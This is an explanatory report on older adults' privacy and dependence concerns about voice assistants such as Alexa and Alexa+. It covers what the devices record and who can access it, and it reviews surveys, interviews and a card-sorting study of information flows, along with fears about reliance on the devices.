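# Older adults' worries about privacy and dependence when using voice assistants, and what they mean for health support

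## How voice assistants work and what they record at home

A voice assistant is software that answers or acts on spoken requests. Familiar examples are Amazon's Alexa, Apple's Siri and Google Assistant. People use them through a phone or a smart speaker, which is a household speaker controlled mainly through the assistant and sometimes fitted with a screen. Older people use them for reminders, information, music, phone calls and sometimes company. Families and care providers are interested because a device that can phone a daughter or remind someone to take a pill might help that person keep living at home.

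Voice assistants raise two worries. One is privacy, because the speaker connects a microphone in the home to a company. The other is dependence, because a person who relies on the device may lose abilities, habits or human contact that they would otherwise have kept. Both worries are easier to judge with some idea of what the device does with speech.

### Who uses them, and why speech helps

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults, found that 24% of people aged 65 and over have a smart speaker, compared with 35% of all adults and 41% of people in their thirties and forties. Other surveys report higher figures, mostly because they include younger people or count more kinds of use. The University of Michigan National Poll on Healthy Aging found in February 2025 that 51% of people aged 50 and over had used a voice assistant in the past year, but this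 included Siri, which runs on phones. AARP, the American membership organisation for people over 50, found in autumn 2025 that 35% of that age group owned a home assistant. Pew's figure is the better guide for people over 65, though it leaves out those who use voice assistants only on their phones and includes some who own a speaker but don't use it.

The newest voice assistants run on the same technology as chatbots such as ChatGPT. Pew Research Center found that 23% of people aged 65 and over use a chatbot, up from 12% in 2024, though the wording of the question changed slightly in between. About 11% have used one to get medical advice.

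The main advantages of speech are physical. People with poor sight don't have to read print, and people with stiff hands don't have to press small buttons. In principle, people who never got on with computers also have no menus to learn, but it is less clear how far this holds in practice. In *Exploring How Older Adults Use a Smart Speaker–Based Voice Assistant*, Kim (2021) had 18 residents of an assisted-living facility near New York, aged 74 to 91, use an Amazon Echo for the first time. They liked the simplicity of talking to it, but most had trouble because the Echo then required the wake word followed by a properly built command, which they found hard to compose. All 18 already used a computer regularly, so the study provides little evidence about people who don't. Hearing loss is a separate obstacle, since an assistant that only speaks poorly suits someone who struggles to hear it over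 background noise.

Although nobody had presented the speaker to the residents as a medical device, 91 of their 234 exchanges with it were about health, including what medicine to take for flu.

### One request, step by step

Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* describe in some detail what happens when someone says, "Alexa, remind me to take my pill at eight." This is the company's own account of its system, and other makers' products will differ in their specifics.

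A wake word is the word or phrase a device listens for before it starts handling a request. Until someone says it, an Amazon speaker by default stores and sends no audio. It only compares the sounds in the room with the acoustic pattern of "Alexa". When it finds a match, a light turns blue and the speaker starts streaming audio to Amazon's servers, beginning a fraction of a second before the wake word. The servers, which have more computing power than the speaker, check for the wake word again. If they don't find it, Amazon stops processing the audio and closes the stream.

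If the servers do find it, they turn the recording into a text transcript. The software then has to identify the request as a reminder, its subject as a tablet, and "eight" as a time. It must either ask whether the person means morning or evening, or pick one. Amazon saves both the recording and the transcript to the account the smart speaker is registered to, unless someone has changed the settings. These saved records show that someone in the house takes medicine and when they take it.

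Alexa can set a simple reminder itself, but a voice app, perhaps one from a pharmacy, can also do it. A voice app is a program, often from another company, that runs inside the assistant; Amazon calls it a skill. The app's developer receives the content of the request, which may include the transcript but not the recording. This can happen even when the person doesn't name an app, because Amazon may send the request's content to several apps and start the one that seems to fit best. The person may hear little sign that an app has started. *Privacy Cards for Surfacing Mental Models and Exploring Privacy Concerns* (Cuadra, Sabie and colleagues, 2026) points out that an assistant can have a single voice and still rely on apps from thousands of different creators.

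Finally, the speaker confirms the reminder, and at eight o'clock it announces the reminder to whoever is in the room. By then the system has made several records from that one sentence, and deleting what was said does not remove all of them.

| Record | Who can reach it | What happens when someone deletes the recording and transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Voice recording | Anyone who can sign in to the account; in a very small share of cases, a human reviewer | Amazon deletes it |
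| Transcript | The same people, and possibly a voice app's developer | Amazon deletes its own copy |
| The reminder itself | Anyone who can sign in, or who is within earshot at eight | It stays |
| A voice app's own records | The app's developer | They stay |

Human reviewers correct the software's mistakes, such as transcribing "Austin" as "Boston". If Amazon has already used a recording to train its systems, it may keep the improved systems even after the recording is deleted.

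### Recordings nobody asked for

The pattern match can start a recording by mistake, such as when someone says the name of a visitor called Alex or an actor says "Alexa" on television. Amazon calls this a false wake. The second check on the servers is meant to catch these mistakes, but it happens after some of the room's conversation has left the house. Any false wake it misses may be saved in the account's history with the real requests. Amazon's explanation gives no rate for false wakes, so readers can't tell from it how often a household should expect one.

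Alexa+, the newer version of Alexa, adds another way for a device to pick up speech not meant for it. Joining Alexa+ turns on Follow Up Mode on compatible devices, according to Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*. This lets a person make another request after the assistant replies without repeating the wake word. Amazon acknowledges that the device may mistake other speech for a request, for example when someone asks Alexa a question and then starts talking to another person in the room. This could easily happen to a couple at breakfast. Leaving Alexa+ doesn't turn Follow Up Mode off.

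Echo speakers have a mute button that turns on a red light and disconnects power to the microphones, so the speaker can't record even if someone says the wake word. On models with a camera, the button also cuts power to the camera. However, while the speaker is muted, a person who has fallen on the other side of the room can't use it to call for help.

### Whoever holds the password

Amazon ties recordings to an account rather than to the person who spoke. The account's history page plays back each recording and shows the transcript and Alexa's answer. Cuadra and colleagues point out that anyone with the password, such as a child, grandchild or technical helper, can therefore access the requests, the tone of voice, any background noise, and whole conversations the device recorded by accident.

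If a son buys his mother a speaker and signs in with his own account, he can see her questions about her bladder in the same list as his own requests. Without the password, she may have no easy way to see that list herself, though speakers with a screen also show the history in the device's menu. The five older adults whom Cuadra and colleagues interviewed did not know who could access their data.

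A usage log stores the requests made to a device and when they were made. Even without the words, the timing of requests shows when somebody gets up and whether their nightly question about the weather has stopped.

The account also allows live connections. With Drop In, a contact who has permission can hear the room without anyone there having to answer, although the speaker sounds a tone and shows a light. The same permission lets that contact see whether anyone has been near the device recently. Live View lets household members see through the device's camera while they are out, and is on by default on some models. This is much more access than most people expect when they are given a speaker, though it might reassure a worried daughter.

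### From fixed commands to large language models

For most of their history, these assistants handled short, separate commands. People used them to set timers, play music, check the weather and switch lights on and off, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Expands Alexa+ AI Assistant to All US Users After Yearlong Rollout*. Badly phrased requests usually failed, and many of the residents Kim studied had this problem.

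According to Amazon (2025), Alexa+, unlike earlier versions, runs on large language models, which have learned from vast amounts of text and compose their own replies. It accepts half-formed thoughts and everyday phrases, and it can continue a conversation over many turns, even from one device to another. It should cope with a request like "Could you nudge me about the blood pressure one, before the news". That removes a barrier for older users, but it also means that people will probably say more to it, and everything they say goes through the steps above.

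The second change is in memory. The original Alexa also kept records, but Alexa+ uses what it has stored to shape later answers. A person can ask it to remember something, and it may also store preferences mentioned in ordinary conversation. Amazon warns that anyone who uses the household's devices may be able to access saved notes. If someone says "remember that I've started on warfarin", a cleaner who uses the device might be able to find out. Amazon may also pass relevant details from earlier conversations to a voice app to help it personalise its service. Amazon gives a harmless example, in which talk of snorkelling gear helps a music app build a holiday playlist, but the same mechanism could presumably pass on a remark about an illness.

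Alexa+ can also order groceries, book a table, and find and arrange an oven repair on the web with, in Amazon's words, "no need to supervise or intervene." It can draft and send email from a linked account, in which case Amazon stores material from the emails, such as contacts and upcoming events, which would include hospital appointments. Voice purchasing is on by default, and Mehrotra (2026), in *Alexa+ just quietly became way more useful*, reports that Amazon has added voice checkout for bookings. A misheard order costs the user money, which makes it a more serious error than the old Alexa mishearing a request for a timer.

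A proactive assistant speaks or acts without being asked, while a reactive one waits for a request. Alexa+ is partly proactive because it also makes unrequested suggestions, such as leaving early because of traffic.

By July 2026, Alexa+ was open to everyone in the United States and Canada and in early access in eight other countries. It is free for Amazon Prime members and costs $19.99 a month otherwise. Echo devices that can't run it keep the original Alexa, so both versions will be in people's homes for some time. The range that Amazon (2026) announced in October includes a bedside clock and a 16-inch display. According to Amazon's *Introducing Alexa+, the next generation of Alexa*, the new Echo Studio, previously a plain loudspeaker, now has a camera.

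Google is making the same move but giving its customers less choice. Its new assistant, Gemini for Home, began to appear in autumn 2025 and has been optional so far, but it will replace Google Assistant on all of Google's home devices on August 2, 2027 (Schenck, 2026, *Google Assistant will stop working on smart speakers and displays*). Owners have until then to upgrade or move to newer hardware (Grush, 2026, *I replaced Google Assistant with Gemini across my smart home*). In late November 2026, Google was still fixing faults in how Gemini handled follow-up commands and requests to stop music (Keverenge, 2026, *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats, and fixes*). Older people who have learned which phrases work with Google Assistant will have to find out which ones still work with Gemini.

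### Dependence and overreliance

People who worry about leaning on a device often run two different problems together.

Dependence means needing the device for something the person could once do, or could still do, another way. For example, a man might keep a chart of his tablets on the fridge for years, then let it lapse once the speaker starts reminding him to take them. If he goes into hospital for a week, he may be unable to tell the nurse what he takes and when, even though the speaker never made a mistake, because he has stopped keeping track himself. Needing a device is not always harmful, and many people depend on spectacles, but the person is left without that help when the device is missing.

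Overreliance means trusting an answer or a function more than its accuracy or reliability warrants. For example, a woman might stop carrying her phone around the house because she assumes she can tell Alexa to call 911 in an emergency. She can still dial a phone herself, but she is mistaken about what Alexa can do. Amazon says Alexa's calling feature can't reach 911 unless the household has set up something extra, such as a linked phone service, and that people should make sure they have another way to reach emergency services. Agents on Amazon's paid helpline can request an ambulance for a caller, but the helpline may fail in an outage.

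A speaker that could always reach 911 would solve her problem, but more reliable reminders would, if anything, give the man less reason to keep up the chart.

Large language models make overreliance harder to notice, because a wrong answer can be as fluent as a right one. Inaccurate answers could be risky when people are managing medications or looking into new symptoms, according to the University of Michigan National Poll on Healthy Aging. Half of the people over 50 in that poll were not confident they could tell when information from an AI was wrong.

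## Finding out what an older person's privacy worries are

To find out which of the information a smart speaker stores would bother a particular person, a family or clinic has to ask, and the answer depends heavily on how they ask. Researchers have used three main methods: surveys, open interviews, and exercises in which people sort concrete examples of who would receive which information. The results can look contradictory. The same woman might say in a survey that she trusts the company, tell an interviewer that the speaker unnerves her, and then, when sorting examples, let Amazon see the questions she asks Alexa but refuse to let her doctor see them.

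### Surveys

In *Privacy Concerns Among Older Adults Using Voice Assistant Systems*, Spangler, Driesse and colleagues (2021) surveyed 55 American outpatients with a mean age of 73.3. Of the 55, 53% had mild cognitive impairment, meaning memory or thinking problems that are worse than usual for their age but less severe than dementia. The patients were taking part in research on whether voice assistants could help detect early cognitive decline, so people strongly opposed to using these devices had probably already declined to join.

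Most participants trusted the system, with 71% believing it used their data with their consent and 67% believing it stored the data properly. But only 43% were comfortable with it monitoring their daily activity, 85% thought the data needed strong protection, and 71% wanted new privacy regulations. The paper concludes that older adults do not have significant privacy concerns about voice assistants. That conclusion is strange, because fewer than half the participants were comfortable with the monitoring, and people can trust a system and still want it regulated.

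The survey questions are part of the problem. Whether a company uses data with consent is a matter of fact, and people who have read the settings may give the same yes as people who are assuming the best. "Data" is also vague. It could mean a request for the weather or a question about incontinence, and respondents had no way to say that they minded one but not the other.

*Privacy concerns of older adults using voice assistant systems* (Spangler, Driesse and colleagues, 2022), a later paper from the same project, adds short interviews with 11 participants. Participants raised concerns about unwanted sharing (five), listening-in (four) and tracking (two). The researchers had chosen those three themes beforehand, so the interviews were unlikely to reveal a fourth kind of worry.

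Privacy also tends to be missing from the quantitative results when researchers pool many studies. *Smart Speakers for Health and Well-Being of Older Adults* (Dino, Leinbach and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 20 studies. Its quantitative results are mostly about uptake and use, while privacy and security appear as a main barrier in what people said in their own words. Someone who read only the quantitative results would think that older people had few reservations.

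### Open interviews

Bonilla and Martin-Hammond (2020), in *Older Adults' Perceptions of Intelligent Voice Assistant Privacy*, interviewed seven people aged 60 or over who had bought or used a voice assistant in the past year. Most had received it as a gift from relatives. All seven had privacy concerns, which is not very surprising because the interviewers asked about privacy directly. The findings about where those concerns came from are more useful.

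Some worries came from odd experiences. One woman described Alexa interrupting a group of four or five people to ask somebody to repeat a question. Other worries came from things people had heard, which the paper calls rumours. Three participants feared hackers. One woman had learned from the news that Amazon employees can hear conversations through Alexa, and calling that a rumour is a little unfair, since human reviewers do hear a small share of recordings. The rest came from not knowing how the device worked. None of the seven fully understood what the companies did with their data, or whether they could delete recordings. One stopped using her assistant because she didn't know enough to trust it.

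None of the seven participants knew that Amazon and Google publish privacy guides. When the researchers showed them the guides, all seven thought the pages could answer some of their questions, but they admitted that they usually skim such pages or just click "agree". One was puzzled by the term "crash reports" and wondered whether the assistant could crash like a computer. The participants asked for pictures and step-by-step instructions instead. A survey would have recorded their worry, but not that some of it came from questions that already had published answers.

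Older people expressed more mixed views in newer interviews. Wolfe, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Caregiving Artificial Intelligence Chatbot for Older Adults*, interviewed 28 people aged 65 to 84 and had each try Alexa. Many were uneasy about weak regulation, and several questioned whether having the technology at home was worth the risk of sharing household conversations with a company. One man was bothered by software listening to his household but not about his online documents. Participants often added that other older people, who knew less about technology, probably overlooked these risks.

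Murad, Munteanu and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy of Voice-Enabled Smart Home Technologies for Older Adults*, held two-hour sessions with 12 people aged 70 to 90, showing them Echo speakers and an Alexa-enabled lock, camera, thermostat and other devices. Participants generally felt that nobody would care about their data, apart from their financial details. They also tended to think of the devices as computers, tablets or phones, so it is doubtful that they understood the added privacy risk of an always-on microphone. Lachs and Mitzner, in *Multifaceted perspectives about digital home assistants and privacy from older adults*, also heard from people with long-term mobility disabilities that nobody would care about their data, though some had strong concerns.

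An older person who says "My data is of no interest to anyone" is predicting what other people will do, and may be wrong. A good interviewer would ask whom the person has in mind, because a son might be interested in when his mother gets up, even if a stranger at Amazon may well not be.

How often older people mention privacy also depends on whether interviewers ask about it. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2021) interviewed 16 patients aged 68 to 90, two geriatricians and three nurses for *Understanding Barriers and Design Opportunities to Improve Healthcare and QOL*. The published sample questions cover daily life, medication and opinions of voice technology, but do not mention privacy. Three patients and two professionals brought up worries about data. One patient, who had worked in the legal field, said it was unclear who received the data and what they used it for. Another had heard from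 friends that Alexa was extremely dangerous and that QAnon was listening. The paper counts both worries under the same barrier, though they have little in common.

Three out of 16 is therefore probably a low estimate, and seven out of seven a high one. Later summaries can also exaggerate a finding. According to *Conversational Agents for Older Adults' Health* (2025), a review of 72 papers, Chen's team found older adults convinced that someone would illegally leak their speech data. Chen and colleagues wrote only that participants were not convinced that it would not leak, and people can doubt that their data is safe without expecting a leak. The review also omits the count, so a reader would naturally assume that most of the 16 expected one.

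### Sorting information flows

Cuadra and colleagues tried to avoid both problems by asking about one specific exchange of information at a time. Their approach came from contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy is kept when information flows fit the norms of the setting they occur in. An information flow is the transfer of a given kind of information about someone from a sender to a recipient under given conditions. A patient who tells her doctor about her bladder follows the norms of a clinic, but the doctor would break them by telling her neighbour the same thing. Under this theory, privacy is not the same as secrecy, and a signed consent form does not guarantee it.

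Describing a flow takes five parameters:

- the sender, who passes the information on
- the recipient, who gets it
- the subject, whom it is about
- the attribute, meaning the kind of information
- the transmission principle, meaning the conditions, such as "in confidence" or "only if she agrees"

A question such as "Do you mind sharing your health data?" doesn't say who would receive the data or under what conditions, so people have to make their own assumptions, which may differ.

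The researchers turned the parameters into a deck of 27 cards. One card named the sender, who was always the participant. Four named recipients: the participant's doctor, an Amazon employee, a contractor paid by Amazon, and the company behind a voice app the participant had been using. Another four named kinds of information, and the last 18 gave conditions, nine for flows the participant had accepted and nine for flows they had rejected. The subject needed no card because it was always "you", and every flow went through Alexa. Some of the wording came from participants. For example, one spoke of "calling" Alexa, so the card about times of use included that word.

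The five participants lived alone in New York City and joined the study through senior centres. They were a 67-year-old Black man with low literacy, three white women aged 82, 85 and 85, and a 62-year-old Latina woman, who was younger than this report's usual minimum age of 65. The researchers looked for people whom technology studies tend to miss. Each participant had used an Echo Show, a speaker with a screen, for at least five weeks.

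The interviewer began each session with general questions, including whether anything worried the participant about having the device at home. Participants then said who they thought each recipient of information was and how relevant each kind of information was to that recipient. Next, they placed the information cards under "appropriate" or "inappropriate". Finally, the interviewer added conditions, such as the recipient keeping the information confidential or selling it, and asked whether the answer changed. Some participants skipped steps when time ran short, and two participants were not asked about voice apps.

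The table shows how many people found each flow appropriate. "Hesitant" means that the person was unsure or attached a condition.

| Information sent through Alexa | To an Amazon employee or contractor (5 asked) | To a voice app's company (3 asked) | To the person's doctor (5 asked) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to a health questionnaire the doctor requested | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| The questions they had asked Alexa | 4 | 1, hesitant | 1, hesitant |
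| A list of their interests, based on how they used Alexa | 4, one hesitant | 0 | 0 |
| The times when they had used Alexa | 2, one hesitant | 3, one hesitant | 4, two hesitant |

One cell in the paper's table is doubtful. It shows one of the 85-year-olds hesitantly letting an exercise app's company know when she used Alexa, but according to the paper's text, she accepted nothing except sending the questionnaire to her doctor.

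The top row shows that changing only the recipient can change whether people accept a flow. The older person is both the sender and the subject, the attribute is her answers to a health questionnaire, and the transmission principle is that the answers travel through Alexa. All five people accepted this flow when the recipient was her doctor, and none did when it was an Amazon employee.

The second row shows that people were not always more willing to share information with doctors than with Amazon. Four of the five would let Amazon see the questions they had asked Alexa, but only one would let her doctor see them, and she was hesitant. One woman said her doctor didn't need to know everything about her, and gave the example of using a dating site. She objected to information reaching someone who didn't need it. *A review of older adults' acceptance of health monitoring tools* (2026) cites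 work by Drira and colleagues in which some older people were unwilling to share even health monitoring data with relatives or with healthcare providers.

Amazon by default keeps the recording and transcript of questionnaire answers given aloud, so the flow that everyone accepted comes with something close to the flow that everyone rejected, even if no employee ever looks at the answers. The cards presented the two flows separately, so the results do not show what the five participants would have said about them together. Anyone planning to collect health answers by voice should ask about the two in combination.

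### Why "I don't care" turned into objections

Before the sorting began, one of the 85-year-olds said she was at a stage of life where she didn't care who found out what she said or did. Once she had the cards, she objected to most of the information flows. She even objected to her doctor learning when she had answered the questionnaire, although she was happy for him to have the answers. The 62-year-old said she had nothing to hide, then rejected many flows and said she did not want her questions to make her look "crazy".

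They were probably answering different questions. When asked "Do you worry about privacy?", a person may think of some vague stranger listening in and sincerely not care. But a card names her doctor, whom she'll have to face at her next appointment. People also learned from the cards about data flows they hadn't known existed. Paper forms don't record the minute someone fills them in, and the 85-year-old had no reason to expect that a spoken one would.

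Resignation probably played a part as well. Most of the five felt that others already violated their privacy constantly and that they had no reasonable way to prevent it. *Data Privacy Concerns Using mHealth Apps and Smart Speakers*, an interview study of mature adults, found similar resignation among people who had already adopted the technology, who accepted a possible loss of privacy in exchange for using it. Someone who says "I don't care" may therefore mean that caring about privacy seems pointless.

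But the exercise may have produced some of the objections itself, because people given a space marked "inappropriate" will probably put something in it. The interviewer's questions could also weaken an objection. The man at first thought Amazon should not know when he used Alexa, but he changed his mind, provided that he could say yes or no, when the interviewer asked what he would think if the information helped Amazon to make a better product. That is a leading question, and a company could use it to get the answer it wanted. So the sorted cards are better evidence of what people consider when they judge an information flow than of what they will finally decide.

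### What the participants misunderstood

The sorting also brought out seven mistaken mental models, a mental model being a user's own understanding of how a system works. Cuadra and colleagues describe them roughly as follows:

- A doctor would have to listen to anything a patient sent through Alexa. In fact, software can turn the speech into text for the medical record. The woman who believed this rejected the flow out of consideration for her doctor's time, and accepted it once the answers would arrive in writing.
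- Answers given aloud carry no record of the time, like a paper form. Digital systems usually log it.
- Nobody can judge people by what they ask Alexa. Anyone with the account password may be able to see the questions, and a company can use them to build a profile.
- Amazon employees know what people buy, but can't hear them at home. Some employees must have access to what people say to the device.
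- Amazon is a delivery service. It also runs the assistant and processes and stores what people say to it.
- Alexa is a single thing. One woman blamed it for not playing the song she wanted when the limit came from Spotify's free plan.
- Alexa itself receives what people tell it. The recipient is Amazon or the developer of a voice app.

Participants' beliefs about who works at Amazon probably matter most for anyone writing a survey. When the researchers wrote "an Amazon employee" on a card, they meant a computer scientist, but participants pictured warehouse and delivery workers. The researchers noticed the difference because they asked, and they explained what they meant before the sorting started. If participants had instead been given a questionnaire with the question "Do you trust Amazon with your data?", they would have answered with warehouse and delivery workers in mind.

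The last item on the list is less clearly a mistake. The researchers debated how to classify the assistant and decided to treat it as a channel, like a telephone. On that view, the 62-year-old, who had grown attached to her device and trusted it more than many people, was mistaking the channel for the recipient. But Alexa+, unlike a telephone, remembers what its owner said last week and uses it in a later conversation. People who use the newer assistants therefore have better grounds for feeling that they are telling the assistant something, although a company still holds the information.

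### Using the method with one person

The paper came out in 2026, but the fieldwork took place by phone and Zoom during the COVID-19 pandemic, before these assistants used large language models. No card covered email from a linked account or what the assistant remembers from conversation, so the five participants never judged the flows that Alexa+ has added.

The omission of family is more surprising. An early version of the deck included the person's child, a friend and a paid carer as possible recipients, but the researchers cut them to keep the interview to about an hour. The final deck therefore did not test the information flow most likely to cause trouble in an ordinary household, in which the relative who set up the speaker can read everything asked of it. Singh and Martin-Hammond (2026), in *Exploring Expectations, Ethical Dimensions, and Values for Voice-Enabled AI Assistants*, included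 family carers, running workshops over four months with three older adults and six carers. Participants raised concerns about using voice assistants for care, including privacy and transparency. The two groups met separately, which seems wise, since a mother may not want to say in front of her daughter what she would rather keep private from her.

The sorting also tired people out. One of the 85-year-olds called it "worse than going to school", though she chose to carry on. Another took two hours and ten minutes and needed a second call. Their deck allowed only 16 combinations of recipient and information, before any conditions were added. The early version had seven senders, 12 recipients, 11 kinds of information and 11 conditions, or more than 10,000 combinations, though many would make no sense. Cuadra and colleagues conclude that nobody can reasonably expect users to set every permission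 themselves. The exercise would probably be even harder for someone with mild cognitive impairment, like about half of Spangler's patients.

A family or clinic doesn't need the whole deck. Four or five information flows should be enough if they are ones the planned setup will create. For one woman these might be Amazon keeping recordings of her voice, a pharmacy's app learning which tablets she takes, her doctor receiving her blood pressure readings, and her daughter seeing the questions she asks. Each can be put to her as an ordinary question that includes the conditions, such as "Would it be all right if your daughter could read what you ask Alexa, without you knowing when she looks?" It helps to find out first who she thinks can see these things now, because her answers may otherwise be based on a mistaken idea of how the system works.

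### Do older people worry less than younger ones?

Spangler and colleagues (2022) compared the 55 older patients with 60 adults aged 18 to 64 and concluded that older people may have fewer privacy concerns. The older group was more confident that the assistant collected data with consent (7.6 against 6.1 on a scale from 1 to 10), stored it securely (7.1 against 5.3) and used it properly (7.5 against 5.1).

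These questions measure trust in how companies behave, which is not quite the same as worry. The question closest to worry was how comfortable people were with companies monitoring their daily activities, and both groups averaged 4.8 on it. Both also agreed that the data needed strong protection (8.2 for the older group and 8.6 for the younger). Fewer older people thought new regulations were critical, 71% against 93%. The paper's results section describes this difference as statistically insignificant, but its table lists a p-value of 0.002, which would be significant by the paper's own standard.

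The groups also differed in ways other than age. Women made up 77% of the younger group and 42% of the older one, although the 2021 abstract gives 58% women for what appears to be the same 55 people, so one of those last two figures may be the percentage of men. The older group also had a higher proportion of white participants. All the younger participants were cognitively healthy, while 28 of the older ones had mild cognitive impairment and one had dementia. The paper compares the groups' averages without adjusting for these differences, so its result is weak evidence about the effect of age itself.

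Spangler and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether the older participants understood the risks. Perhaps they trusted the companies because they knew less about where the data went. A woman who believes that Amazon only delivers parcels, for example, has no reason to worry about what it does with her voice. The mistaken beliefs that Cuadra's team found fit this explanation, and so does the fact that participants in Murad and colleagues' sessions confused smart speakers with computers and phones.

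But not knowing what happens to their data can make people anxious as well as calm. The seven people interviewed by Bonilla and Martin-Hammond knew little about this, and they all worried, partly because they didn't know. Some informed people are calm too. In *Elderly Perception on the Internet of Things-Based Integrated Smart-Home System*, the researchers made sure that participants knew about the privacy issues, and most still thought privacy mattered much less than other considerations. One participant reasoned that they and other older people could not interpret the readings, so it was better for neighbours, friends or family to have them and be able to help. The same study cites South Korean research in which older people worried less than younger ones, but education influenced the result.

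Knowing that an older person has used the technology is not enough to tell us what their privacy worries are either. *Effects of communication style, anthropomorphic setting and individual differences on older adults* cites work by Ghorayeb and colleagues, who found that older people who had tried home monitoring had fewer privacy concerns than those who had not. Those who had tried it may have learned that the risks were small, got used to the monitoring, or been less worried to begin with and so more willing to try it.

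None of these studies asked younger and older people the same factual questions about where their data goes and then had them judge the same data flows. A study that did this could separate the effects of age and knowledge, ideally by comparing groups with similar education and cognitive health. So far, the evidence supports only the claim that one sample of older patients trusted companies' handling of voice data more than a younger sample did. If an older patient says she isn't worried, it is still worth asking where she thinks the recordings go.

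## Finding out what older people fear about depending on the device

Older people may find fears about dependence harder to bring up than worries about privacy, because those fears are mostly about themselves rather than about what other people might do with what they hear. *Conversational Agents for Older Adults' Health* found nine studies in which older people voiced concerns about assistants of various kinds. All nine reported worries about privacy, and the review lists five that reported worries about dependence.

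"I don't want to depend on it" can mean at least four things. The person may be afraid of losing their judgement, moving less, seeing fewer people, or looking unable to cope. The difference matters because easing one fear can make another worse. A speaker that suggests a walk every morning might keep a man active, but it would infuriate him if he dreads a machine telling him what to do.

Much of the research concerns on-screen characters and robots, and in several studies the participants had only seen pictures of them.

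### Losing judgement

For *User Requirements Analysis of an Embodied Conversational Agent for Coaching Older Adults* (2021), Santini, Stara and colleagues ran focus groups in Austria, Italy and the Netherlands about a digital health coach, an animated figure on a phone that would encourage exercise and social activity around the time of retirement. Forty-five people took part in the first round and 60 in the second. Their average age was about 60, and some were colleagues or relatives of the retirees. They saw comic strips and mock-ups but did not use the coach. The pandemic prevented a third round with a working version.

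Many participants thought a coach that was too proactive might start to make people's decisions for them. A 66-year-old Italian woman spoke of a "violation of decision-making capacity". Another, aged 64, said that retirement meant no more schedules and that she didn't want technology forcing her to do things. Most people in all three countries wanted a coach that waited for a request. They were more afraid that the coach would boss them around than that their minds would weaken, and a speaker that responds only when asked is largely free of that bossiness.

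In focus groups with 25 older people who lived alone, Chung and colleagues (2023) heard something closer to a fear of mental decline. Smart speakers were among the devices they studied. According to *Conversational Agents for Older Adults' Health*, participants worried that getting used to fast answers would leave them less motivated to think critically and learn new things. A reactive speaker does not protect against this, since it still gives people the fast answers they ask for.

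Kowalski, Skorupska and colleagues (2019), in *Older Adults and Voice Interaction*, had seven retired people in Warsaw, aged 64 to 89, try a Google Home connected to lamps, a fan and a television. The barriers the researchers list include a fear of relying on the device too much, losing creativity and getting too little mental exercise. The paper gives no quotation or count for this fear, and the researchers had asked about possible threats, so perhaps only one person raised it, after prompting. All seven were active and had better than basic computer skills.

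Fear for memory in particular hardly appears in these studies. Kowalski's participants actually wanted the speaker as a memory aid.

### Moving less

The same entry in Kowalski's list mentions a lack of physical exercise, which conflicts with what the participants praised. One thought voice commands could "save a lot of time, walking and searching", and another liked being able to sit there, bored or tired, and just say things. For an 85-year-old who rarely goes out, walking to the light switch may be a fair share of the day's exercise.

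*Mapping Ethical Blind Spots in the Use of New Technologies* (Wangmo, Tian and colleagues, 2025) quotes an older person in Switzerland on how this might happen with Pepper, a humanoid robot. The person said it would be good to get up for a glass of water now and then, but "if I then have the Pepper, then I'll do it no more." A smart speaker can't fetch water, only save trips to a switch, a telephone or a radio, so the loss of activity should be smaller, though smart locks and curtains will add to it.

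Santini's focus groups are poor evidence for this fear, although *Conversational Agents for Older Adults' Health* cites them for it. According to the review, participants feared becoming inactive because they would rely on the agent for everything, even to bring their slippers. Santini and colleagues do not report this remark, and the coach they studied was a figure on a phone, which could not bring slippers. Many participants wanted the coach because it would get them moving. The review also overstates what Chen's team found about data leaks, so its one-sentence accounts of other studies, including Chung's, deserve some caution.

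### Swapping people for a device

Chi and colleagues (2017) tested a digital pet avatar, an animated animal that keeps its owner company. *Conversational Agents for Older Adults' Health* reports that the older people who tried it enjoyed its companionship but worried that it would replace contact with real people. The study ran for three months, so their worry is stronger evidence than a reaction to a mock-up would be.

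A pet avatar is only for company, whereas most people have other uses for a smart speaker. But some housing providers are trying speakers as company too. *Like another human being in the room* (Astell and Clayton, 2024) describes a programme in which a provider of supported accommodation worked with a technology company to see whether speakers could relieve loneliness among its oldest residents. The title is presumably meant as praise, but it also fairly describes what Chi's participants feared.

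A speaker can also replace people without being a companion. If a daughter phones every evening to check that her father has taken his tablets, they probably talk about other things as well. Once the speaker takes over this check, she has one less reason to phone. One man in the Swiss study valued even his contact with the people who delivered his food, because they got to know each other after a while.

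### Looking unable to cope

A 64-year-old Italian woman told Santini and colleagues that such a system was for old people who could no longer manage alone. "Thinking I need it, makes me feel even older," she said. Others were less blunt, saying they might want a coach in 10 or 30 years.

This fear is easy to miss because it often sounds like lack of interest. Several studies in *Conversational Agents for Older Adults' Health* found that older people recommended these devices for somebody else, usually someone with a disability or a mental health problem. A family that hears "I don't need it yet" may explain the features again, which will not help if those features make their relative feel old.

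One advantage of speakers is that having one in the kitchen doesn't mark someone as old, since people in their thirties and forties own them more often than people over 65 do. Embarrassment is more likely to come from what the speaker says aloud. In the Swiss study, a family carer liked the idea of a vibrating watch because it wouldn't embarrass her relative in a café. A speaker that reads out a reminder about incontinence pads while friends are visiting is much less discreet.

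### Where older people and carers differ

Wangmo and colleagues published their study in December 2025, but they did the interviews in 2021 and 2022. They spoke to 27 older people with an average age of 87, 17 family carers and 23 professional carers, mostly nurses and care staff. They showed them pictures of wearable devices and home sensors, including cameras, and a video of the robot Pepper. They did not show smart speakers, so the findings are a guide to how these groups think about relying on technology rather than what they think of Alexa.

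| Worry | Older people | Family carers | Professional carers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot does things for the person, who stops doing them | Raised | Raised | Not raised |
| Staff trust a device's readings over what the person tells them | Not raised | Not raised | Raised |
| The person settles for the robot's company and withdraws from others | Not raised | Raised | Raised |
| Carers with cameras visit less | Raised | Not raised | Raised |
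| The robot replaces human care | Raised | Raised | Raised |
| A visible device marks the person as needing care | Raised by very few | Raised by very few | Not raised |

The paper gives no counts for most of these, and a worry that a group did not raise may still be one it has.

The groups disagreed most about company. Older people and professional carers thought the robot Pepper might ease loneliness by chatting or by helping someone keep in touch with relatives. Only the professional carers feared that an older person would settle for the robot's company and stop going out. Older people worried that staff might rely on the camera instead of visiting. Family carers saw it as a benefit that sensors could reassure them without a visit.

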